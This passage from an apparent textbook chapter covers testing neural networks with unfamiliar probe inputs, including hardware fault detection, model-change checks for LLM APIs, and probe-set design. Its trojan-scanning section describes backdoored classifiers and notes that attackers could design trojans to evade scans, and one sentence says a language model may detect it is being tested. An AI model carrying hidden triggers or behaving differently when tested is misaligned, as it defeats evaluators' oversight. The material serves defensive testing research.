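With $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs, the algorithm keeps low both the share of test inputs it labels wrongly and the share of new familiar inputs on which it abstains. Apart from logarithmic factors, both shares are at most on the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the available classifiers are. Like the program that learned the costs of roads, this algorithm can label an input unlike anything in training if every classifier that fits the data gives it the same label.

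For a simple classifier, $d$ might be 10, and 100,000 examples would make $\sqrt{d/n}$ equal to 1%. For a neural network, $d$ can be in the millions, so the guarantee would require far more labelled examples than most projects have. A car also can't wait for a batch of signs before labelling the first one. As with the road-cost program, the guarantee holds only if one of the available classifiers is right about every test input, and none of them is right about a Chinese sign with no European counterpart.

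## Unfamiliar inputs as tests for hardware faults and tampering

A tester with a new component has to work out how a sound one would respond to each probe. This is easier when engineers only want to check whether a component in service still matches a version they trust, because they can use the trusted version's recorded output as the expected response. That output doesn't have to make sense, so even a patch of noise can be a good probe.

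### Why stored weights drift

Training leaves a neural network with thousands or millions of weights, the numbers that determine its output. In an ordinary computer, the weights have to travel between memory and processor whenever the network runs, which takes time and energy. Some newer chips avoid this by storing each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny memory cell (the inverse of its resistance) and doing the arithmetic in the memory itself. Inputs arrive as voltages $v_i$, and the current through column $j$ is

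$$I_j = \sum_i v_i\, g_{ij}$$

where $g_{ij}$ is the conductance of the cell in row $i$ and column $j$. This is the weighted sum that a network layer needs.

But conductance is a physical property, and it can change while the software stays the same. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring the Health of Emerging Neural Network Accelerators with Cost-effective Concurrent Test*, list several causes. Writing a value into a cell is imprecise, cells vary from the factory, heat and electrical noise disturb them, and their resistance drifts with time and use. Some cells get stuck at their highest or lowest resistance. The researchers, a different team from the one that proposed the energy score, model imprecise writing by multiplying each weight by a random factor:

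$$w' = w\,e^{\theta}, \qquad \theta \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

With $\sigma = 0.3$, about a third of the weights end up more than 35% too large or more than 26% too small.

A network can still work fairly well with a lot of this damage. A small classifier of handwritten digits was right on 99.04% of test pictures when undamaged, 96.02% at $\sigma = 0.3$ and 86.61% at $\sigma = 0.5$. Measuring accuracy this way takes 10,000 pictures or more, and the extra use can cause wear on this kind of chip.

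A few ordinary pictures won't reveal the damage, because the network usually separates their classes by a wide margin. With two classes whose raw scores differ by $d$, the probability of the higher-scoring class is $1/(1+e^{-d})$. Suppose damage reduces $d$ by 0.4. If $d$ was 8, the probability falls from 99.97% to 99.95%, which is hard to notice. If $d$ was 0.1, the probability falls from 52% to 43% and the label changes. Liu and colleagues found that the class probabilities for ordinary pictures moved by only about 0.01 on average even at $\sigma = 0.4$, when accuracy had dropped below 92%.

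### Corner-case pictures and noise patterns

The calculation suggests testing with pictures near the boundaries between classes. A picture on the boundary between two classes is mainly sensitive to damage affecting those two, and ten classes form 45 pairs. Liu and colleagues therefore looked for pictures close to all the boundaries at once. They ran existing pictures through the sound network and kept the 50 whose raw scores, or logits, had the smallest spread:

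$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i-\bar z)^2}$$

A picture with raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 has a spread of 1.70, while one with scores of 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 has a spread of 0.08 and is a much better test. "Corner" pictures like the second come from the ordinary test set, so they are unusual for the network but not out-of-distribution in the usual sense.

Few real pictures are equally close to every class, so the researchers also made test patterns from scratch. They started with random noise, kept the weights fixed and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent, the method that normally adjusts weights during training. They wanted the sound network $f_w$ to give every class the same probability, and a copy with simulated errors, $f_{w'}$, to be almost certain of one chosen class. The pattern $X$ minimizes

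$$L(X) = -\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n} l_i \log f_w(X)_i \;-\; (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{n} l'_i \log f_{w'}(X)_i$$

Here every $l_i$ is $1/n$, while $l'_i$ is 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.5. With ten classes, the loss can't fall below half of log 10, or about 1.15, and it reaches that value only if both networks' outputs match their targets exactly. The search stops when the sound network's outputs have a spread below 0.001 and the damaged network's outputs are within 0.001 of their target.

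For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, this produced ten patterns, one per class. They look like noise and nothing like digits.

Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 damaged copies of the digit classifier, 100 at each of ten levels of $\sigma$ from 0.05 to 0.5. They also simulated 600 damaged copies of a network that classifies the everyday pictures in CIFAR-10, and ran separate tests with random errors in up to 1% of the weights. An earlier self-test had used adversarial pictures, so they compared all three kinds of test image, using 50 of each. A network counted as damaged if its class probabilities moved by more than 3% or 5% on average. The table gives the share of damaged copies detected, averaged over all levels of $\sigma$.

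| Test images | Digits, 3% limit | Digits, 5% limit | CIFAR-10, 3% limit | CIFAR-10, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 71.6% | 49.7% | 34.7% | 8.1% |
| Corner | 100% | 94.8% | 100% | 94.7% |
| Noise patterns | 84.4% | 71.9% | 91.7% | 74.0% |

An adversarial image is designed to cross a decision boundary while the weights stay fixed. It may end up well inside the wrong class, where a small change in the weights has little effect.

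Corner pictures detect the most damage, but noise patterns give a better idea of how serious it is. The digit classifier's output on corner pictures already changes strongly at $\sigma = 0.05$, where it has lost only 0.03 points of accuracy. Between $\sigma = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.4$, it loses more than four points, and the average change in probability rises from 0.075 to 0.104 for noise patterns but only from 0.108 to 0.126 for corner pictures. Knowing the severity helps in choosing a repair, because some damage needs only a remapping of the weights, while worse damage may need retraining. Noise patterns also gave stable results with only ten images, whereas adversarial pictures needed about 150.

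### A single test vector

Ahmed and Tahoori (2023), in *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection*, reduced the test to one input, which hardware engineers call a test vector. They adjust an image until the sound network's raw scores, one for each class, have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The starting image can be noise or a stock photograph unrelated to the training data, and the adjusted photograph looks the same as the original. The chip stores the image and runs it periodically. From the mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of the new scores, it calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far they have moved from the expected bell curve:

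$$D = \log\frac{1}{\hat\sigma} + \frac{\hat\sigma^2+\hat\mu^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

The result is 0 if nothing has changed. With a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1.01, it is about 0.00015, which exceeds 0.0001, the highest threshold in one of the paper's comparisons. Making the image doesn't require the training data or any simulated damage.

Ahmed and Tahoori simulated 1,000 damaged chips at each level of damage for six ImageNet classifiers with up to 201 layers. The test detected every chip whose weights they had disturbed with random noise. When they flipped individual bits instead, it missed a few chips at the lowest fault rates. Lowering the threshold to 0.0000001 removed the remaining misses in that comparison.

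The 100% figures come from simulations that leave out circuit details and assume that the converters reading the currents work perfectly. On a real chip, harmless fluctuations would also shift the scores, so a very low threshold would probably cause false alarms. The test also uses only the mean and standard deviation of the scores, so it would miss damage that swapped the scores of two classes, since neither number would change. Both numbers are unreliable when there are few scores, so Ahmed and Tahoori recommend the test for networks with about 20 classes or more. That includes a road-sign classifier with 164 classes but excludes a digit classifier, which has 10.

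A follow-up, *Few-Shot Testing* (2024), replaces the fixed image with one whose values come from a tuned probability distribution. A sound network should respond with low uncertainty, and higher uncertainty indicates damage. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 100% coverage with one test vector, while an older method's coverage fell from 86.7% with nine vectors to 30% with one. A single input therefore works only if engineers design it for the purpose.

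### Self-tests that need no unfamiliar input

Familiar pictures can also make sensitive tests. In *A Self-Test Framework for Detecting Fault-induced Accuracy Drop in Neural Network Accelerators*, Meng, Hosseini and Yang (2021) simulated 1,680 patterns of damage, counted how often the label for each ordinary test picture changed, and kept the pictures whose labels changed often under every kind of damage. The chip counts as faulty if any of these labels changes in service. At fault rates above 0.02%, 15 such pictures missed fewer faulty networks than 50 of the corner pictures. Further pictures help to identify which of three kinds of fault is present, but the diagnosis was right only about 60% of the time.

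*Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays* (2025) tests a chip's arithmetic circuits directly. The chip is a digital grid of multiply-and-add units that loads the network's weights one block at a time. After loading each block, it feeds four fixed test vectors through the grid in four consecutive clock cycles. A correct response makes it very likely that no fault will affect results computed with that block. The test can't expose every circuit fault, because the loaded weights don't exercise every part of the circuit.

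Some methods check a chip while it works and need no test inputs. In *Concurrent Self-testing of Neural Networks Using Uncertainty Fingerprint*, Ahmed and Tahoori (2024) add a second output to the network and train that output so that its largest value stays near 1. An alarm goes off when this value leaves its normal range. The range excludes the lowest 2.5% and highest 5% of values from a fault-free network, so the expected false-alarm rate is about 7.5%. The measured rates were between 7.25% and 12.5%.

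The method also depends on inputs in service resembling the training data. A strange road sign might push the value out of range on a working chip, and the alarm wouldn't show whether the chip or the sign was the cause. A stored test pattern avoids this ambiguity because the input is the same every time.

Meyers, Sadeghipour Roodsari and Tahoori (2026), in *Concurrent Fault Detection for Binary Neural Network Accelerators via On-Chip Voltage Monitoring*, detect faults from the chip's supply voltage rather than the network's output. Faults change which circuits switch on and off, which changes the voltage. They tested this by deliberately introducing faults in physical chips. On a traffic-sign classifier processing 30 pictures a second, their detector combined evidence from successive pictures and took 0.37 seconds to find flips in 5% of the weights. It detected more than 99% of such cases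 without false alarms. It couldn't find flips in 1% of the weights within an acceptable time, but those flips lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### Comparing a deployed model with its reference

Weights can also change because somebody changes them. The owner of a model may upload it to a cloud provider and later want to check that the provider is still running the same one. Comparing accuracy is little help if the altered model behaves normally on ordinary inputs. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, used the owner's copy to find inputs whose outputs depend as strongly as possible on the weights $W$. They start with an ordinary picture $x$ and make small changes that increase

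$$S = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W} \right\rVert_F^2$$

This is the sum of the squared rates at which the outputs change with the weights. The owner records the outputs for a few such pictures and later sends the same pictures to the cloud. One picture may not be enough, because a weight has no effect on the output when the neuron feeding it is inactive. He and colleagues therefore choose pictures that together activate as many neurons as possible.

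The tests covered several kinds of altered model, including a traffic-sign classifier that misread stop signs. The method detected more than 99% of the alterations with fewer than ten pictures, even when the cloud service returned only a label. The pictures are sensitive to alterations in the model but still look ordinary, so they are not obviously unfamiliar inputs.

Customers who use a language model over the internet usually have no copy of it. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use a record of its earlier answers instead. They look for prompts where two tokens (words or pieces of words) are almost tied as the most likely start of the answer. These "border inputs" are the language-model equivalent of corner pictures.

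A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, controls how randomly the model chooses between tokens. With two candidate tokens whose raw scores differ by $d$, the model chooses the higher-scoring one with probability $1/(1+e^{-d/\tau})$. At a temperature of 0.01, increasing $d$ from 0 to 0.01 raises this probability from 50% to 73%. If one token is already far ahead, the same change has almost no effect. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become easier to detect on prompts where the top tokens are tied and harder to detect on other prompts.

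They send very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep the prompts that produce different answers. They then record 50 answers to each of five such prompts, and every later check collects three more per prompt. One prompt is not enough, because an unchanged model that is equally likely to give either of two tokens will still give the same one three times with probability 1/4. If the answers are independent, the chance of this happening on all five prompts is 1 in 1,024.

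In laboratory tests on altered open models, the method reached an AUROC of 0.90 at an estimated cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks, while the best rival with the same access reached 0.61 at that cost. The researchers then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. In one case, the provider's public change log confirmed that it had replaced the model with an entirely different one. Such a change isn't necessarily a fault, since the new model may be better. The recorded answers come from whatever model was running on the first day.

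### Scanning for trojans without the original

Sometimes the suspect model has no trusted earlier version. A downloaded classifier, for example, may contain a trojan, hidden behaviour that appears only when an input includes a secret trigger. In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025) propose a scan, TRODO, that doesn't require knowing the trigger. They argue that a trojan distorts a classifier's class boundaries and leaves "blind spots", regions where the classifier treats unfamiliar inputs as familiar. If so, a small change to an unfamiliar picture should raise a trojaned classifier's confidence more than a clean one's.

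The scan works as follows:

1. Take a set of unfamiliar pictures $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and record the classifier's confidence in each, meaning its highest class probability.
2. Adjust the pixels of each picture in ten small steps to raise that confidence, keeping the total change within a limit $\epsilon$. Call the result $x_i^*$.
3. Average the increases and compare the result with a threshold.

The average is the model's signature:

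$$S(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\mathrm{conf}_f(x_i^*) - \mathrm{conf}_f(x_i)\right)$$

If confidence rises from 0.12 to 0.45 on one picture and from 0.10 to 0.37 on another, the signature is the average rise, 0.30. Whether that is suspicious depends on how much a clean model's confidence would rise.

Mirzaei and colleagues train a clean reference model on a public dataset. They set $\epsilon$ to the smallest change that raises this model's average confidence on unfamiliar pictures to 0.5, from around 0.1 when there are ten classes. They then fit a bell curve to the logarithms of the reference model's confidence increases and set the threshold so that the largest of 50 increases would stay below it with 95% probability.

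The scan works better with near-OOD pictures, because they start closer to the classifier's boundaries. If a few clean training pictures are available, the researchers rotate them, distort them and paste pieces of them into the wrong places until they no longer show a valid example of any class. Otherwise, the researchers do the same to pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a public collection. The table gives the scan's accuracy with different sources of unfamiliar pictures.

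| Source of unfamiliar pictures | Scanning digit classifiers | Scanning CIFAR-10 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 94.6% | 78.7% |
| House numbers | 92.3% | 82.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| STL-10 (everyday objects) | 70.9% | 96.8% |

As expected, everyday objects work well for CIFAR-10 but poorly for digits. However, the source also determined $\epsilon$ and the threshold, so nearness alone may not explain the differences.

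Across five datasets, TRODO correctly identified whether a model contained a trojan 79.4% of the time without any training data and 90.7% with a little, when the trojans sent every triggered input to the same class. Half the models were clean, so guessing would score 50%, and the best earlier scan averaged 79.3%. On classifiers of German traffic signs, TRODO scored 84.8% and 96.6%, respectively. It did less well on the public benchmark TrojAI, where its accuracy ranged from 61.3% to 86.2% and one older scan beat it in three of the six rounds.

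Most flags would be false where trojans are rare, as with alarms about unfamiliar road signs. If one downloaded model in 100 has a trojan and the scan is right 90.7% of the time on both clean and trojaned models, fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. A flag would then be a reason to examine the model further or get it from another source.

The scan needs the model's weights to raise the confidence efficiently, so a customer who can only send inputs to a model over the internet can't use it as designed. Its accuracy also depends on the confidence target for the reference model. On CIFAR-10 classifiers, accuracy was 91.0% with a target of 0.5, 81.0% with 0.6 and 77.4% with 0.8. The default of 0.5 was best on four of the five datasets, but a user without a collection of known trojaned models can't check whether it suits a new case. An attacker may also anticipate the scan and design a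 trojan to evade it.

Another weakness is that the reference model isn't a copy of the suspect. Its increases show how much confidence varies between pictures in one clean network, but the scan requires a measure of how much it varies between clean networks. D'Amour and colleagues found that even networks trained identically except for the random seed can differ widely on unfamiliar pictures. A model with another design or training set could differ more, so an unusual signature might come from an innocent difference. Testing several clean models of the same design would make the threshold more trustworthy.

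### What a reference adds

The hardware tests and the trojan scan both use inputs to which sound and faulty networks should respond differently. Both take the expected response from a network known to be sound, so testers don't have to decide whether a network should label a noise pattern or abstain.

An exact reference also makes a failure much stronger evidence of a fault, because a sound component will almost never fail. In the earlier example, one failure raised the chance of a fault from 10% to 47%. If an exact reference reduces the sound component's failure rate from 5% to 0.1%, the same failure raises the chance to 98%. A pass can also be strong evidence against a fault if the test is sensitive enough. If a faulty component fails 99% of the time, one pass lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 0.1%.

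With a reference, it is also reasonable to search for revealing inputs. Without one, this is risky because the same search might succeed on a sound component. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by making their test patterns from the sound network and simulated damage before they test a chip. Mirzaei and colleagues search the suspect model itself, but run the same search on a clean model and compare the results.

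A component can match its reference and still be faulty, because the reference may have the same fault. If a skin-lesion classifier relies on ink marks, it will do so even on a chip in perfect condition, and finding that fault requires a judgement about what the classifier should do. A newly trained component has no earlier sound version to compare against, so the tester has to justify each expected response and estimate how often sound components would fail to give it.

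## Choosing probe inputs and measuring the results

Without a trusted reference, a tester has to find suitable unfamiliar inputs, justify an expected response for each one, and collect enough of them to support a conclusion. A mistake in any of these steps can cause false alarms or missed faults.

### Sources of probe inputs

The easiest probes to obtain are images from other datasets, such as chest X-rays or house numbers for the European sign classifier. A detector that accepts these images has a serious problem, but rejecting them is weak evidence that it works well, because they differ from road signs in so many ways that a trivial cue is enough to reject them.

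Engineers can make a harder test by training a copy of the classifier without, say, ten of its 164 classes and using pictures of those ten signs as probes. The cameras and roads are the same as in the training data, so only the signs are new. Strictly, the result applies only to the copy, because the classifier in the car has learned all 164 classes.

Software can also add snow, fog or blur to pictures whose labels are already known. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) tested a stop-sign recognizer this way, using German traffic-sign pictures. The recognizer missed 3.33% of ordinary stop signs and 32.6% of those with synthetic snow. With a runtime monitor added, it missed 7.9% of the snowy signs that the monitor let through, but the car would have had no answer for the signs the monitor rejected.

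Corruptions test only the conditions someone thought of, and a coverage measure doesn't solve this. In a second study, Sahu and Carlan tested a network that finds railway tracks. They counted how many pairs of scene labels, such as a type of weather and a type of object, appeared in the test pictures. The pictures covered 712 of 714 pairs, but the weather labels didn't include fog. Adding synthetic fog lowered the network's score on a standard overlap measure from 57.68% to 43.87%. Sahu and Carlan used synthetic effects because collecting new pictures was too laborious, and they leave open whether such pictures can replace real ones. A few photographs of real snow would help a tester check synthetic snow.

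In a simulator, a tester can change one condition at a time and find, for example, the fog density at which the classifier's output changes. But a detector may flag a simulated picture because of how the simulator draws it. The tester should therefore include simulated signs in clear weather, because if the detector flags those too, fog is not the reason.

Generative models can vary an object's shape, position, texture and colour. In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) had a model generate a picture of a chosen class, then adjusted the numbers inside the model until the classifier gave a wrong answer. They tried this on classifiers with deliberately planted faults, such as telling castles from palaces by whether the sky is cloudy, and found faults that existing methods missed. Planting a fault is also a good way to check a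 probe set. If the probes don't reveal a known fault, passing them is little evidence that a new component is free of it.

Sensor faults are easy to imitate, and detectors handle them badly. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested detectors for ImageNet classifiers on 17 kinds of simple artificial image, including the plain black, white and grey frames that a broken or covered camera might produce. On one network, the Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white and grey frame as in-distribution, but only 2.8% of frames in assorted single colours. It failed several of these tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks, although it was part of the best detector for natural photographs.

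A small probe set for the European classifier could draw on all of these sources. Suppose the classifier's operational design domain covers six countries by day and night, including in light snow and in fog with at least 100 metres of visibility.

| Probe | Source | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign in clear weather | Held-out photographs | "Stop" |
| Stop sign at dusk, with almost no colour | New photographs | "Stop" |
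| Stop sign with light snow | Corruption and real photographs | "Stop" |
| Legible 50 limit partly behind a branch | Simulation | "50" |
| Stop sign in fog with 50 metres of visibility | Simulation | Flag, even if the label is correct |
| Sign from a withheld class | Withheld classes | The copy abstains |
| Chinese sign with no European counterpart | Another dataset | Abstain |
| Sign that people can't assign to any class | Generative model | Abstain |
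| Chest X-ray | Another dataset | Abstain |
| Black frame | Imitated sensor fault | Abstain and report a camera fault |

The probes whose expected response is an ordinary label would catch a component that abstains too often. The stop sign at dusk would also expose a detector that flags every picture without colour.

### Generated pictures with the wrong label

An expected response can be wrong. If the tester expects "stop" but the added snow has made the sign illegible, even a sound classifier will fail the test. Software engineers ran into this problem when they began generating test images automatically.

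Dola and colleagues examined three generators that altered pictures of handwritten digits or house numbers to find inputs that eight classifiers would get wrong. They counted a generated picture as invalid if a generative model of the training data gave it a low probability. They chose the cut-off that best separated digits from pictures of clothing, or house numbers from CIFAR-10 pictures. By this standard, 42% of the generated pictures were invalid on average, including every picture from one of the generators.

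The invalid pictures also distorted neuron coverage, a popular measure of test quality defined as the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate. Including these pictures raised coverage for one digit classifier from 69% to 81%, so an engineer aiming for high coverage would have had a reason to keep them.

Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020) had already asked, in *Cats are not fish*, whether the errors such tools find are faults in the network or the result of outliers it could not be expected to handle. Their experiments covered 42 networks and 1.2 million test inputs. Testing and retraining that took the training distribution into account gave results up to 21.5% better than retraining that ignored it. A follow-up, *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing* (2021), counts a generated picture as an outlier if its unfamiliarity score is above the 99th percentile for familiar data.

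These verdicts all depend on which model computes the score. When Dola and colleagues examined digit pictures from a generator called DLFuzz, their main model rejected 36% to 46% of the pictures made for three classifiers and less than 1% of those made for a fourth. A second generative model rejected all of them.

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) instead had people judge validity. They counted a picture as valid if a person could confidently give it one of the classifier's labels. Five generators started from pictures of the digit 5 or of pizza and altered them until a classifier gave a different answer. Two of 220 recruited assessors then labelled each result. Two automatic validators, one of them Dola and colleagues' method, accepted 84% of the pictures and agreed with the assessors 78% of the time. The table shows some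 cases where the measures disagree. It omits pictures on which the two assessors disagreed about validity.

| Generator and pictures | Valid by Dola and colleagues' method | Valid according to people | Valid pictures that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, digits | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| DLFuzz, digits | 37% | 100% | 99% |
| Sinvad, house numbers | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| DeepJanus, house numbers | 0% | 61% | 9% |

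The training digits all have a pure black background, so the generative model assigns a low probability to a digit on a slightly grey one, even though people can read it easily. Dola and colleagues' 42% is therefore too high an estimate of how many pictures were useless. A legible digit on grey is a good probe, and the expected response is the digit shown. Dola and colleagues suggest testing a classifier only on valid inputs but its OOD detector on a wider range.

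A worse problem is that, on average, only 38% of the valid house-number pictures kept their original label (last column). In the others, the generator had changed the digit, for example from a 5 to a 1, so the classifier's supposed error may have been the correct answer.

Newer generators do better on some tasks. *DILLEMA* (2025) reports that people found a changed label in only one of 300 generated pictures. In its driving scenes, though, pedestrians were still present after the alteration in only 11 of 13 usable answers (84.6%), so the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 98%. A tester who expects a car to brake for a pedestrian needs to know that the pedestrian is still in the picture.

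Automatic quality scores are not enough to decide whether a picture is a valid test input. *TestifAI* (2026) shows that recognizable and unrecognizable pictures can get the same score on a common measure of realism. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) got better results by combining several measures with active learning, in which the program selects examples for people to label. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), people also report when they are unsure whether a picture's label still applies. A tester should drop these uncertain pictures from a probe set, or decide in advance that the component should abstain on them.

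### Familiar objects in unfamiliar test sets

It is also a mistake to require the classifier to abstain on a picture that has a correct label. For example, a collection of Chinese signs will contain speed limits that look just like European ones. If the classifier correctly labels one "60", the test will record a failure.

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random pictures from each of the common "unfamiliar" datasets for objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They found such objects throughout the standard tests for ImageNet detectors.

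| Test set | Pictures that contained a familiar object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some overlaps came from the class names, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others were accidental. For example, pictures in the "striped" class of Textures often showed a zebra.

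These errors penalize good classifiers. In one picture of an empty desert road, a strong network recognized a pole, which is an ImageNet class, with enough confidence for its detector to accept the picture, and the test counted this as a mistake. A weaker network didn't recognize the pole and had low confidence, so the test counted it as correctly detecting an unfamiliar picture. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated pictures from Species, the share of pictures wrongly accepted fell by 33.2 percentage points for the Mahalanobis score and 25.6 points for confidence. The contamination had therefore hidden part of the difference between the two scores.

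To replace these sets, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a set of 5,879 pictures in 64 classes, and checked every picture themselves. Liang and colleagues later used NINCO along with ImageNet-OOD, another hand-checked set of 31,807 pictures. They also call ImageNet-O a valuable benchmark, although about a fifth of the ImageNet-O pictures that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked were familiar.

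Separate results for each class also reveal failures that an average can hide. The best detector on NINCO, with its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, still accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often took for sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which it confused with bagels. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the result for every class. For the sign classifier, this would mean reporting a detection rate for each row of the probe table.

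### Leakage

A clean probe set can still give an inflated result if engineers have already used the same kind of input to tune the detector. This is called leakage. Suppose they try 20 detectors on 50 Chinese signs, and each detector would catch 80% of such signs in the long run. If the results are independent, the best of the 20 will catch about 45 of the 50 on average. If they chose that detector, they would report a detection rate of 90%, but it would catch only about 80% of new Chinese signs.

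Fresh pictures of Chinese signs remove this error, but a detector that engineers have adjusted until it rejects Chinese signs may have learned what those signs look like and may still accept signs from Japan. To find out how it handles unfamiliar signs in general, the tester needs kinds of sign that were not used to tune it. Similarly, when judging published detectors, Bitterwolf and colleagues treat an improvement across most of their 64 classes as better evidence than a higher average, which may reflect fitting to a narrow range of test pictures.

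Leakage can also happen through pretraining. Many ImageNet classifiers are pretrained on a larger collection that includes some of the supposedly new classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether this gave detectors a particular advantage on those classes and found no substantial difference. The risk is still worth checking for withheld traffic signs, because a network pretrained on internet pictures has probably processed many of them.

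### What a clean result proves

Suppose the classifier correctly abstains on 300 Chinese signs, chosen independently from a large collection. Its miss rate on that collection could still be above zero. If the miss rate is $p$, the chance of no misses in 300 probes is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If 300 probes produce no misses, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%, because a higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. When there are no misses, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of probes, so showing that the rate is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 probes without a miss. One miss in 300 raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

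The bound applies only to the collection from which the tester drew the probes. It does not cover Japanese signs or black frames, and it does not cover Chinese signs in heavy rain if the collection has no such pictures. The probes also have to be independent. If the 300 pictures show only ten signs, and all pictures of one sign get the same response, the tester effectively has ten probes and the bound is 26%.

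### Alarms and thresholds

A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate sounds good. But suppose one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar. In 100,000 frames, the detector catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raises 4,995 false alarms on the other 99,900. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.9\%$$

With a camera that takes 30 frames a second, this means about 90 false alarms a minute. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%. By the rule of thumb, demonstrating a rate that low takes more than 3,000 familiar frames without a false alarm. A probe set for a detector therefore needs far more familiar inputs than unfamiliar ones.

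A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable detector at such a low false-alarm rate. Consider two detectors:

- Detector A gives 95% of unfamiliar inputs a higher score than any familiar input, and the other 5% a lower score than any familiar input.
- Detector B gives 5% of familiar inputs a higher score than any unfamiliar input, and the other 95% a lower score than any unfamiliar input.

Detectors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.95. Detector A can catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs with no false alarms. Detector B can't catch any until its threshold is low enough to flag 5% of familiar inputs, so it is useless in a car that can tolerate false alarms on only 0.1% of frames.

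AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. If every familiar input scores 0.50 and every unfamiliar one 0.51, the AUROC is a perfect 1, but a small drift in the scores could put both groups on the same side of the threshold. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, criticize the usual measures for not taking enough account of the threshold and propose one that penalizes poor separation between the two groups. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), which concerns arc welding, also calls the choice of threshold critical in practice. A tester should fix the threshold before running the probes and report the detection and false-alarm rates at that threshold alongside the AUROC.

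### Repeated and varied probes

A component that passes a probe once may fail it on a second try, or fail a slightly different probe. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters for language models, using 544 questions such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three variants that require the same skill. A family stayed in the test only if at least three of four people answered the original correctly.

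Kelly and colleagues chose the questions because at least one of several earlier models had got them wrong, so the questions are not necessarily outside the training distribution. The results are still useful for designing probes, because a model can also succeed once on an unfamiliar input without succeeding consistently.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then counted a family, meaning the four versions of a question, as passed only if a model answered each version correctly four times. The five models' average fell to 86%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. All five gave at least one correct answer in every family, but because there are only 136 families, the 95% confidence interval for that perfect result extends down to 97.3%.

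The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% of single answers right. If its errors had been independent, it would have passed about 70% of families ($0.978^{16} \approx 0.70$). It actually passed 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Repeating a question therefore revealed little about this model compared with changing the question. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly, and the rest came from questions it sometimes answered correctly.

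Small changes to a question often affected whether models answered it correctly. Among the 12 best models, most question families with any error had errors on only one of the four versions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version received 78 wrong answers, while the other three received 11 in total. A tester who had used only one of those three would probably have missed the weakness.

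Kelly and colleagues selected questions that had caused errors, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions. But the researchers used some of these models' answers when checking the questions and deciding which to drop, so the final selection wasn't independent of the tested models. They published only 112 questions and kept the rest private to limit leakage. Testing language models is also difficult because a model may detect that it is being tested.

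An image classifier in service usually has no random element, so it gives the same answer each time it receives the same picture, and repeating a probe exactly adds no information. The tester should instead photograph the snowy stop sign from several distances and angles, with different amounts of snow, and record how often the classifier reads every version correctly.

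## Language models and questions they cannot answer

An engineer who tests a road-sign classifier can describe its training data, for example as 164 classes from six countries. A large language model learns from a large part of all public text, which is much harder to describe. It is also hard to tell from a question's wording whether the question is unfamiliar to the model. Most long questions are strings that nobody has typed before, but a model can answer many of them because it has learned the words and facts involved. A question can also resemble thousands in the training text and have no answer, such as "When did the Beatles release 'Turquoise Submarine'?", which asks about a song that doesn't exist.

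Tests of language models therefore mostly define unfamiliar questions by what a correct answer would require. This is close to Valentin's definition of an in-distribution input, which also requires a true label. The tester can often check the requirement before running the model.

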